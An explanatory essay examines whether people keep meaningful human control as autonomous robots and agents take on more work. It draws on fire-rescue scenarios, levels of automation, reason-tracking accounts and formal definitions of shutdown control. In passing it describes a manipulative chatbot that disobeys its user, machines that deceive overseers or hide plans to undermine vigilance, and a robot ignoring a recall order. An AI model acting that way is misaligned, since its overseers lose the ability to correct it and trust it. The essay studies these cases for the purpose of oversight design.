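# Can people keep control when autonomous teammates take on more tasks in complex, changing environments?

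## What the question asks: people, machines and changing environments

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and one autonomous machine that depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal. Fire brigades, hospitals, armed forces and software companies use such teams or are trying to build them, and the machines' share of the work is growing. Researchers disagree about how this affects human control. Some think people must do more of the work themselves as the surroundings become more complex and change faster. Others think good team design lets machines do more while people stay in charge. The dispute draws on engineering, psychology, military ethics and law, and a fair part of it arises because these fields use the same terms differently.

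### A commander and four robots

A fire commander stands outside a burning warehouse with four search robots, and there may be people inside. In the first arrangement, the commander steers each robot using its camera feed, and none turns a corner or opens a door until told to. In the second, the robots find their own way, divide the rooms among themselves and search them while the commander watches a map. They also make some of the rescue choices, such as which of two people to drag out when there is time to save only one before the ceiling fails.

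Something close to the first arrangement already exists. On 13 May 2025 the Limburg-Noord fire brigade in the Netherlands used its remotely steered robot for the first time, at a fire in a shop of 1,000 square metres. The robot fought the fire from outside, then entered the building, which hazardous substances had made too dangerous for firefighters. Verhagen's Delft doctoral thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), reports that the brigade wants a more autonomous robot, because driving by camera becomes harder as visibility drops and adds to an already heavy workload. Verhagen would give such a robot much of the physical work, but recommends against making it responsible for deciding which victims can be rescued, which is what the commander's second arrangement would do.

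### Complex is one thing, dynamic another

An environment is complex when it has so many interacting parts that nobody can list in advance every situation that may arise. It is dynamic when it changes while people are making decisions, so waiting has a downside. Psychologists who study problem solving distinguish the two. *It Requires More Than Intelligence to Solve Consequential World Problems* lists the number of variables, the connections between them and their change over time as separate features of a hard problem. *Complex Problem Solving* quotes Ward Edwards, an early theorist of decision making, who attributed the difficulty of dynamic decisions to "an environment which changes while you collect information about it".

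Complexity and change can occur separately. Suppose the fire is out and engineers have propped up the warehouse. Inside are collapsed shelves, leaking drums and tangled cable, and pulling at one shelf may bring down two more. The warehouse is complex, but nothing moves until somebody touches it, so the commander can spend an hour on a single decision. Now suppose a fire is spreading at a known rate through a bare hall with one door and one visible casualty. Only a few things can happen, but the commander has little time to decide. The burning warehouse with an unknown floor plan is both complex and changing.

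People can manage a simple dynamic system badly even when they have all its controls. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder had students play fire chief in a simulated forest, a uniform grid of 18 by 18 squares with eight firefighting units. The task was dynamic because it required a series of interdependent decisions in real time, in a situation that changed both by itself and through the player's actions. In the first experiment, ten students sent an average of 3.2 units to nearby fires that needed one. They sent 4.2 to distant fires that needed four, but still lost 5.7 squares of forest, when correct orders from the starting positions would have limited the loss to four. In a second experiment, students who could not move their units before the fire broke out did not distinguish between fires that needed few units and fires that needed many. The participants were undergraduates,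 not fire officers, so the results are weak evidence about professional skill.

Complexity and change also cause problems for a team at different times. Complexity makes it hard to instruct a robot beforehand, because the instructions will miss cases. Once the robot is working, change makes it risky to stop and ask, because the fire spreads while it waits for an answer. The burning warehouse has both problems, so neither telling the robots everything first nor having them check with the commander will work as a general rule.

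### Automation, autonomy and the word "teammate"

Automation means that a machine carries out a function that a person would otherwise perform. Autonomy is the degree to which the machine acts without someone else's direction, and it can vary from one task to another. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* divides autonomy into two questions: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A soldier who may act only on an order has little autonomy for that action. A spacecraft that shuts itself down when it detects a fault has a great deal of autonomy to protect itself, even if the shutdown follows a simple rule. A search robot may be free to choose its route without the commander's direction but not to decide whom to rescue.

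The line between carrying out a person's decision and making one is blurred. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a series of weapons in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that its crew made at launch. An intelligent naval mine has more freedom because it explodes when it recognises a given acoustic signature, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has even more. In their view, experts have to judge where in this series the machine starts to decide for itself, based on how much freedom it has in interpreting its orders.

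Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues write in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* that interaction with a machine becomes teamwork when the activities and outcomes of person and machine depend on each other and the machine has some agency, meaning it acts independently and takes initiative. A helmet or a map meets neither condition, even if a soldier relies on it heavily.

Not everyone accepts the word "teammate". In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) states that computers are not teammates. He later proposed terms such as "supertools" and "tele-bots" because he thinks talk of teammates misleads users about what they are getting. The committee behind the National Academies report acknowledged that the AI systems of its day fell well short of good teammates, but kept the word because it draws attention to coordination. Search dogs and drones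 worked alongside people after the Surfside apartment block collapsed in Florida in 2021, and people could work with a dog without assuming that it searches as a person does or carries the same responsibility. The disagreement is mostly about what the word leads people to expect. In its minimal sense, an "autonomous teammate" is a robot or software agent that chooses some of its own actions and coordinates with people, and the term implies nothing about loyalty, equal rank or blame.

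### The supervisor's five roles

Supervisory control lies between steering a machine and leaving it alone. A person sets goals, monitors a machine that acts by itself, and steps in when needed. The engineer Thomas Sheridan gave the idea its standard form. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces his strict definition, in which the person gives commands and receives reports only now and then, while the computer runs a continuous inner loop of sensing, acting and correcting.

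Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five successive roles. Before the robots go in, the commander *plans* which parts of the warehouse to search and what risks to accept. The commander then *teaches* the robots by turning the plan into instructions, such as to search certain rooms first, turn back above a certain temperature, and call if they find someone. The commander *monitors* the robots as they work, watching for failures and departures from the plan. When the search is complete or something goes wrong, the commander *intervenes* by taking over the steering or giving the robot a new goal. Afterwards, the commander *learns*, recording what to do differently at the next fire.

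The sequence returns to an earlier step in two places. Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御における人の役割* ("The human role in supervisory control"), describes how a supervisor who notices something odd goes back to monitoring more closely, but may still overlook or misread the problem. After switching off the automatic mode, the supervisor has to work out a response and teach it to the machine, and this is where a wrong diagnosis does damage. An account published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) counts diagnosis as a separate role, bringing the total to six. Diagnosis is probably the hardest part of the commander's job. A robot that has stopped moving may be stuck, blinded by smoke or waiting beside a casualty, and each situation calls for a different order.

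### Ten levels, and an assumption inside them

In 1978, Sheridan and his colleague Verplank also produced a scale of ten levels of automation that researchers still cite. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting for the person. It reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person entirely.

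The scale is a single line with the person at one end and the computer at the other, so more autonomy for the machine means less control for the person. Shneiderman objects that this trade-off is an assumption and not a finding. He replaces the line with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, so that a design can score high on both. He points out that the six-level scale for self-driving cars adopted the same trade-off. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, a review from January 2026, still treats separating the two axes as his key insight. The National Academies committee blames the scale's readers more than the scale itself, saying they have wrongly taken it to imply a conflict between human and machine control. Sheridan himself said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels.

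Another difficulty is that a level describes one kind of decision, and a team makes many kinds. The commander's robots might choose their routes at level 7, reporting each turn after making it, but handle rescues at level 5, waiting for approval. No single number describes that team, and an average would hide the most important fact about it, which is that the robots need approval for rescues but not for routes.

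### In, on and out of the loop

Lawyers and soldiers more often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Human Rights Watch applied the terms to weapons in 2012. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and uses force by itself, but an operator supervises it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) is an argument about US defence policy. It describes the same three positions as direct involvement, oversight and absence, and grants that the concept is undoubtedly appealing as a simplification.

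In the warehouse, the commander is in the loop if the robot waits for approval before it drags anyone out. If the robot starts dragging without approval but the commander can still stop it, the commander is on the loop. A commander on the loop may still have little control, and Human Rights Watch counted weapons as effectively out of the loop when the supervision over them was very limited. A commander with two seconds to stop a rescue and three other robots to watch has an override button but little chance to use it in time.

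The Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* observes that people who use these terms also seldom say which loop they mean. The commander may be out of the steering loop and in the rescue loop at the same time. Tsamados and colleagues note that in machine learning, "human in the loop" can instead mean that people's feedback improves a model's predictions.

### Knowing what is going on

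An override is only as useful as the commander's knowledge of the scene. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For example, the commander sees that the third robot has stopped, understands that smoke is blocking its sensors, and foresees that fire will cut off its staircase within two minutes. A commander who sees only that the robot has stopped knows where it is, but not why it stopped or that it is about to be trapped.

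People tend to lose this knowledge when they hand over tasks, because they have fewer chances to notice things once they stop doing the work. Tsamados and colleagues describe the result as the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which the operator is slow to spot a fault, or spots it but cannot respond properly. One of their examples is the US Patriot air-defence missile, which has a history of firing on friendly forces. After an investigation, the US Army acknowledged that Patriot operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft tracks they were supposed to be following.

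Decisions about people's lives require knowing more than positions and temperatures. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) count ethical and legal facts as part of the situation. In this wider sense, a commander lacks situation awareness if they know where each robot is but not that one of the rooms is a staff crèche.

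### Why hand anything over, and what the two sides say

People often cannot steer every machine by hand, even if doing so might seem safer because delegation reduces what they know. In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why armed forces want machines that can act without an operator, and all three also apply to the warehouse. The radio link may fail in a tunnel or behind thick walls, and a robot that moves only on command would then stand still in the fire. Events may happen too fast for a person to react, as when a room's contents ignite almost at once. There may also be too many machines, since one person can steer one robot through smoke, perhaps two, but hardly four.

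The first of the two opposing views is that a human must directly control more of the work as the setting becomes more complex and changes faster. The argument is that no instruction covers unforeseen situations and a machine's errors do the most harm in them, so a person should make the decisions when they arise.

The second view holds that a well-designed team can preserve both human control and task success while machines do more. In this view, control comes from how the team divides its work, communicates and shifts tasks between members, and it need not shrink each time a machine takes over a job. *"New" Challenges for Future C2 (2025)*, a paper on military command and control, accordingly criticises approaches that split control between human and system as if only one could hold it.

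Both sides want the control to be meaningful, that is, good enough that the machine's conduct responds to human reasons and that others can fairly hold a person responsible for it. The two views also overlap. Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) expect that properly designed teaming could one day combine the advantages of both. Their reasons for moving away from direct control include high speed, weak communication links and large numbers of machines, but they advise that more direct forms of control may better suit unpredictable and risky jobs. The commander at the warehouse faces all of these conditions.

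## What it takes for a person to be in control

Both sides of the dispute want human control to be meaningful, so they need to know what control consists of. Philosophers have tied it to reasons and responsibility. Writers on human oversight have tied it to what a supervisor can know and do, and computer scientists have tied it to how a machine responds to an order. These accounts agree about many cases, but they disagree about whether people control a machine that serves them well while ignoring their orders, and whether people who keep missing their goals are in control.

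### Tracking and tracing

Much later work builds on the account of control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold people responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees every reason to help someone in the street, but cannot go out, does not respond to reasons. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the process is somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for controlling it.

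*Tracking* requires the machine to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons had been different, the machine would have acted differently. Suppose the robots in the burning warehouse search the office first because the commander believes a night guard is inside. When the guard walks out the front door, robots that track this reason move on to other rooms. Until then, robots that chose the office only because it was nearest would have behaved the same way.

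*Tracing* requires that the machine's behavior lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the machine can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. The condition fails if no single person meets both requirements. For example, the manufacturer's engineers may know that thick smoke blinds the robots but assume that the fire brigade is responsible for using them properly, while the commander accepts that responsibility but believes that the robots can see through smoke.

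The reasons a machine responds to need not be the operator's own. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules a society has adopted, rather than one driver's interpretation of them. This leaves open whose reasons count. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, says the concept of meaningful human control is meant to avoid situations in which no moral agent is responsible. But as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Veluwenkamp also worries that some reasons apply to everyone. Everyone has a reason to save a life, so a robot's response to that reason does not show that the commander in particular is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that such reasons reach the machine through someone's role, just as the duty to bring a crew home comes with the commander's post. They accept that this limits the account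 to cases where someone holds such a role.

A machine can also respond well to every immediate reason but still act against a person's broader plans and commitments. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply tracking to cars that can drive themselves or be driven by a person. Such a car may brake, merge and yield correctly while failing to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues imagine a software secretary that has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. Over a week it turns away mostly students, whom its user is committed to supervising, but someone checking one refusal at a time would miss this pattern.

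### What designers and overseers need

Tracking and tracing tell an engineer little about what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn them into four properties of a system made up of people and machines:

- **An explicit moral domain.** Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself. Designers should also specify where the system *ought* to operate, given the values at stake, and keep the machine inside those boundaries.
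- **Compatible representations.** People and machines need matching pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. If the driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software assigns the steering to the driver, nobody is steering.
- **Ability, authority and responsibility that match.** A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority over the machine, and their authority should not exceed their ability to use it.
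- **Explicit links between actions and decisions.** People should know that they are responsible when they make a decision with moral consequences. Afterwards, others should be able to find the decisions that led to a given outcome.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that these links may require more than tracing originally did. A suitable person must exist somewhere in the chain, and the records must also lead to that person.

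In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give four conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for a person overseeing a risky system to be effective at reducing its risks. The person needs *causal power*, meaning that their intervention makes a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues call a disconnected stop button a pseudo-option because pressing it changes nothing. The person also needs *epistemic access*, or enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it. They need *self-control*, which can be destroyed by exhaustion or by a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. They also need *fitting intentions*, since a capable overseer who does not care about the risk will not reduce it.

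Sterz and colleagues equate the first three conditions with moral responsibility, so they see an effective overseer as a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the conditions to job design and suggests that motivating work could make those intentions more likely. The conditions are stricter than tracing in one respect. An engineer in another city might satisfy tracing for the warehouse robots but would not meet the conditions, because the engineer cannot call a robot back from a staircase.

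### Formal definitions of control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, reduce the problem to a single instruction, the order to shut down. The machine acts, the person orders it to stop or lets it continue, and the machine complies or does not. Their definition of control over shutdown has three parts:

- **Obedience:** if the person orders a shutdown, the machine shuts down with probability 1. This must hold even for orders that the person would never give in practice.
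- **Vigilance:** the person orders a shutdown whenever the information they have implies that they would be worse off, on average, if the machine continued. A machine that deceives the person or hides its plans can undermine this.
- **Caution:** shutting the machine down leaves the person, on average, no worse off than a chosen neutral level.

Control requires caution, which rules out cases where a robot would obey an order but the person cannot reasonably give it. For example, a robot propping up a ceiling above a casualty would leave if the commander told it to, but the commander can hardly give that order because the ceiling could fall on the casualty.

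Carey and Everitt prove that a machine meeting all three requirements leaves the person at or above the neutral level on average. They also propose checking whether a person is in control by asking what would happen if that person's values changed. In their example, one version of a chatbot built to keep people talking manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. But it has worked out what the user wants, so it still ends the conversation whenever that is better for them. The user benefits but is not in control, because if they came to care only about being obeyed, the same behaviour would be worth −1 to them, against 0 for shutting the chatbot down. They prove that only obedient machines that also preserve vigilance pass this check for every change of values that does not itself make the person less vigilant.

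The proof's conditions are hard to meet. Vigilance has to be certain, and both vigilance and caution depend on what is truly good for the person, which nobody can fully specify for a machine. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training machines to explain the consequences of their plans, but they expect some existing methods to fall short.

The commander also has four robots to direct, and each could obey while the group performs badly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models several people who each delegate to their own machine. It distinguishes control, which is whether a machine acts in line with its own person's preferences, from cooperation, which is whether the machines work well together. Each depends on alignment and capability. For control, alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the person's preferences and the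 machine's, measured on a common scale, so identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones score 0. Capability is how close the machine comes to its best available response to what the others do.

In one example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a coast road worth 2. If both choose the same route, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. Suppose the passengers have the same preferences as their cars. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. If they split up, one would get 6 and the other 2, an average of 4. Each passenger has perfect control of their own car, yet together they do worse than they could have. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this shortfall can be arbitrarily large. In the warehouse, four obedient robots might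 similarly all take the best staircase and block it.

### Involvement, feelings, trust and success

A person can be involved in a process without controlling it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on. The operator takes part but has neither the information nor the options to direct the process. A person can also have control without being involved at the last moment, though how much involvement control requires is disputed. In the case of autonomous weapons, the philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks that careful targeting procedures before deployment can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, but doubt that today's commanders understand these weapons well enough for the procedures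 to work.

Feeling in control is different from being in control, although the feeling can be accurate. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. But a driver may feel in control of a car that would not respond in time, so *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) pairs questionnaires about partially automated driving with measures of what drivers do.

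Trust is an expectation about how the machine will behave, and even well-founded trust can weaken control. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system works reliably, but they then know less when it fails. A commander who trusts robots too little may have full control and use it to overrule them when they are right.

Success is harder to separate from control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. On this view, control of the crops is not enough for a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, because the farmer will stay hungry. The paper lists four requirements for control: the ability to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity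 to deal with disturbances; and parts whose goals fit together. Sourbut and colleagues similarly count a machine's incompetence as a control problem, even if its preferences match its user's perfectly.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven separate control from good results more sharply. They hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is guilty for that reason. This separation is more useful for comparing team designs, because a team can fail for reasons unrelated to who was in charge. Suppose the commander of a warehouse rescue wants everyone out alive, but orders the robots out when the ceiling of the east wing starts to sag. If the robots obey and people are left inside, the rescue has failed even though the commander was in control.

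| | Goal reached | Goal missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Control kept** | The robots leave at once and bring the last casualty out through another door. | The robots leave at once, and the ceiling falls before anyone can reach the last casualty. |
| **Control lost** | One robot ignores the order, goes under the ceiling and brings the last casualty out alive. | One robot ignores the order, and the ceiling falls on it and the casualty. |

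A brigade that counted only rescues would rate the disobedient robot's lucky dash above the orderly retreat. It would find out later that it had lost control, perhaps when a robot ignored an order to stay away from a firefighter. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A commander who loses control of one robot may still control the operation if the other three respond and the crew can work around the one that doesn't.

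### Four hard cases

A crew selects an enemy ship and launches a guided torpedo at it. For van Diggelen and colleagues, meaningful control requires people to make all the moral decisions, but machines may carry out decisions that people have already made, so the torpedo meets their standard. It also satisfies tracking, which requires a system to respond to people's reasons, as long as the facts at launch still hold. If the enemy ship surrenders while the torpedo is running, the crew's reasons change but the torpedo's course does not. On Carey and Everitt's definition, the crew lost control at launch unless they can abort. The accounts differ because some apply to the decision and others to the time after it. In practice, this difference matters more when more can change after the decision. Little can change during a torpedo's few minutes in open water, but a great deal can change while a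 mine waits for months. Control exercised in advance gives people longer to deliberate, as van Diggelen and colleagues note, but with less accurate information about the situation.

A user who approves every request without reading it has causal power, because a refusal would stop the machine, but lacks the knowledge to use it. They would approve a harmful request as readily as a harmless one, so their approval does not make the machine respond to their reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues conclude the same about a manager who signs off an AI system's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines people's control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Approving requests unread is passive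 loss. The user may still be responsible, because they could have understood the requests and chose not to read them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's discussion of drunk drivers supports this. Drivers too impaired to control a car are still responsible for a crash if they chose to drink knowing that they would drive.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. It had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a robot that always rescues whoever is closest to the door may choose the same person as a commander who wants to rescue the most badly hurt. But if the most badly hurt person were further inside, the robot would leave them there. Under the tracking condition, the commander is not in control of this robot, however often their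 choices coincide. A record of correct results is therefore weak evidence of control unless the tests include cases where the machine's rule and the person's reasons lead to different choices.

A driver who is handed the wheel two seconds before a crash has formal authority and a working steering wheel. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a last-second alert limits the driver's ability to steer to safety, so holding the driver fully responsible would break the match between ability, authority and responsibility. Even less time can be enough in other situations. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when someone hits a stop button milliseconds before a factory robot would injure a worker. That person already knows what is happening and has one obvious remedy, while the driver first has to work out where the other cars are and which way is clear.

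Drivers and other operators may be blamed for an automated system's failure even when they had limited control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. The operator nearest the failure takes the blame, which protects the technology at that person's expense.

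Elish's main historical example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace it because somebody had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed the mistake. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

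Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to explanations that consider only them. Designers had left out the gauges, managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe, and regulators had neglected valve maintenance. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had plenty of causal power but very little epistemic access. This combination did more damage than having no power would have.

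Baum and colleagues offer a way to hold people accountable without scapegoating them. Someone who delegates work to a machine must explain the limits they set, whether or not they were at fault. In the two-second handover, the carmaker would have to explain why it designed the alert to come so late.

### Is "meaningful" too vague to test?

Critics say meaningful human control is ill-defined, ignores operating conditions and gives designers no concrete guidance. The definitions above do depend on words such as "relevant", "sufficient" and "proper". As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede, two inspectors could accept tracking as a condition but disagree about which moral reasons are relevant, and therefore about whether a given robot meets it.

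Sterz and colleagues reply that the vagueness is intentional. Someone checking university applications needs different powers from someone standing beside an assembly robot, so a single threshold would be wrong for one of them. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and call overseers effective when they are effective enough for the setting. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have tried to make the idea more specific with four properties, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have tried to do so in their work on cars. Flexibility is reasonable as long as somebody sets the threshold before the work starts, because almost any arrangement can pass if they set it after an accident.

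A usable test can combine parts of these accounts. A person has kept control of a human-machine team if two things are true:

1. Outcomes stay within limits that the person set, across a range of disturbances.
2. The person can change the goals or limits in time, and knows enough to do so.

The test covers a range of disturbances, so succeeding by luck is not enough. It also requires the person to have time and knowledge, so the unread approvals and the two-second handover fail. The torpedo's crew keeps control only while it can still abort or redirect the weapon. The team does not have to reach its goal, so the orderly retreat from the east wing passes. The person does not need good intentions either, since someone can be in control while doing something wrong.

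Before sending the robots into the warehouse, the brigade could write down the limits, such as that no robot enters a room above a certain temperature or moves a casualty without approval. Trainers could cut the radio link, block a staircase or disable a robot, and see whether the robots stay within the limits. They could also time how long a recall order takes to work, and stop the exercise to ask the commander where each robot is and why it is there. The result would still depend on which disturbances the trainers had thought of, and nobody can list every possible disturbance in a complex environment.

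## The argument that complexity calls for more human control

No fire brigade can rehearse every disturbance, and people who want more human control in complex, changing settings start from that fact. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Complex, changing settings produce situations that nobody foresaw.
2. Machines fail in such situations, or misjudge what matters in them.
3. People cope with such situations better than machines do.
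4. People should therefore have more control in complex, changing settings.

The claims about unforeseen situations and about machines are well supported, but the claim that people cope better is more doubtful. The conclusion can also mean two quite different things.

### Situations nobody foresaw

In their paper on team design patterns, van Diggelen and colleagues imagine a person at a military base who sends a drone to photograph a village from low altitude. The person plans a route that avoids the sacred buildings, so a human has made the moral decision before take-off. If a funeral procession comes along the road below, the drone has no instruction to turn away, because the planner knew the village well but planned for an ordinary day.

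Such surprises become more likely the longer a machine works alone and the more ground it covers. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, says that a commander's legal assessment at launch may no longer hold by the time the weapon strikes. The risk grows with the area the weapon covers, how long it operates and how quickly conditions change, and is highest in and near cities.

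One objection is that many surprises don't change what people should do. A roof can fail in a hundred ways that no commander has imagined, but if the right response to all of them is to get out, nobody needs to imagine them. The argument therefore depends on how many different responses the situations call for, and a mathematical result applies to that number.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

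W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he described a controller that responds to disturbances, where the disturbance and the response together determine the outcome. He assumed that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. To produce the same outcome every time, the controller therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where variety is the number of distinct possibilities.

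Suppose there are 64 equally likely disturbances and the controller has 8 responses. If we group the disturbances by the response they get, there are at most 8 groups, so at least one group contains 8 or more disturbances. The disturbances in that group all get the same response, so by Ashby's assumption they produce at least 8 different outcomes. However the controller assigns its responses, it can't reduce the number of outcomes below 8. Reducing it to one would take 64 responses.

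The law also has a form that uses entropy, written *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits. For equally likely possibilities, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so 64 disturbances have 6 bits and 8 responses have at most 3. With *D* for the disturbance, *R* for the response and *O* for the outcome, the law is:

H(O) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

In the example, the outcome keeps at least 6 − 3 = 3 bits of uncertainty, which again requires at least 8 outcomes. The bound holds because, once the response is known, each disturbance leads to a different outcome, so the outcome is as uncertain as the disturbance. Learning the response can reduce the uncertainty about the disturbance by at most H(R).

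The reduction reaches H(R) only if the controller matches its responses to the disturbances. If it chooses responses without any information about the disturbances, the outcome stays at least as uncertain as the disturbance was. By this measure, a commander who has 64 possible orders but cannot see what has gone wrong is no better off than a commander who has one.

Ashby's law explains why unforeseen situations are a problem for a machine whose responses its designers fixed beforehand. If the disturbances double to 128 and the responses stay at 8, at least 16 outcomes remain. But the law applies whether the responses come from software, a person or both. A commander who steers by hand also has a limited set of responses, and delegation may multiply them.

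One way around the limit is to find a response that works for many disturbances at once, which Ashby's assumption rules out. Such responses often protect the machine by giving up the task. For example, ordering the robots out keeps them safe whatever has happened inside, but it leaves the casualties there. The other way is to reduce the number of disturbances. With 16 disturbances instead of 64, the same 8 responses could reduce the number of outcomes to 2.

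### How machines go wrong

A machine can misjudge a new situation even when its sensors work perfectly. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person activates it. It strikes when its sensor readings match a target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. Target profiles work best for objects like warships, which are military objectives by their nature. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use. A school may be a lawful target while enemy troops occupy it and protected again once they leave, even though its shape stays the same. People are harder still to judge, because a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is protected but may look much like one who is fighting.

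In war, opponents also try to make machines fail. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. A warehouse fire can be just as complicated, but it involves no opponent looking for weaknesses in the robots.

One objection is that this evidence concerns particular machines, and their failures do not show that every future machine will fail in the same situations. The ICRC's definition is broad enough to include land mines, which respond only to pressure or proximity. Engineers may build a machine that recognises surrender or a funeral, which would avoid some of the errors above.

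However, more capable machines can be harder to predict, so people still have a reason to control them even if they fail less often. The ICRC considers weapons that continue to learn after activation, and some complex swarms, likely to be indiscriminate by nature because their users cannot adequately foresee what they will do. Ashby's law favours a machine with many responses, but a commander who has to answer for the machine needs to know which response it will choose. A flexible machine may handle a new situation that a rigid one might mishandle, but do so in a way that its commander would never have allowed.

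### Do people judge better in hard cases?

People can notice things that nobody told them to look for. Van Diggelen and colleagues use this to explain why crews should stay in control of the Reaper, a remotely piloted military aircraft. Its pilot, sensor operator, mission coordinator and intelligence analyst can recognise that flying visibly over a village may cause panic, even if their orders do not mention it. The argument is plausible, but it is about what people can notice and does not measure how often they do.

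In studies that measured performance, people often did badly. Students fighting simulated forest fires in Brehmer and Nählinder's study lost more forest than necessary, although the fires followed simple rules. Medicine is a more demanding comparison because the cases are hard and the people are trained.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built as a panel of AI doctors. Each proposes a diagnosis, then they order tests, debate and check the answer before agreeing on one. At each step, the system has to decide what to find out next and whether a test is worth its cost. According to 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 exceptionally difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks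 and internet searches, and 22% without them. On cases from US emergency admissions, which are more like ordinary hospital work, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

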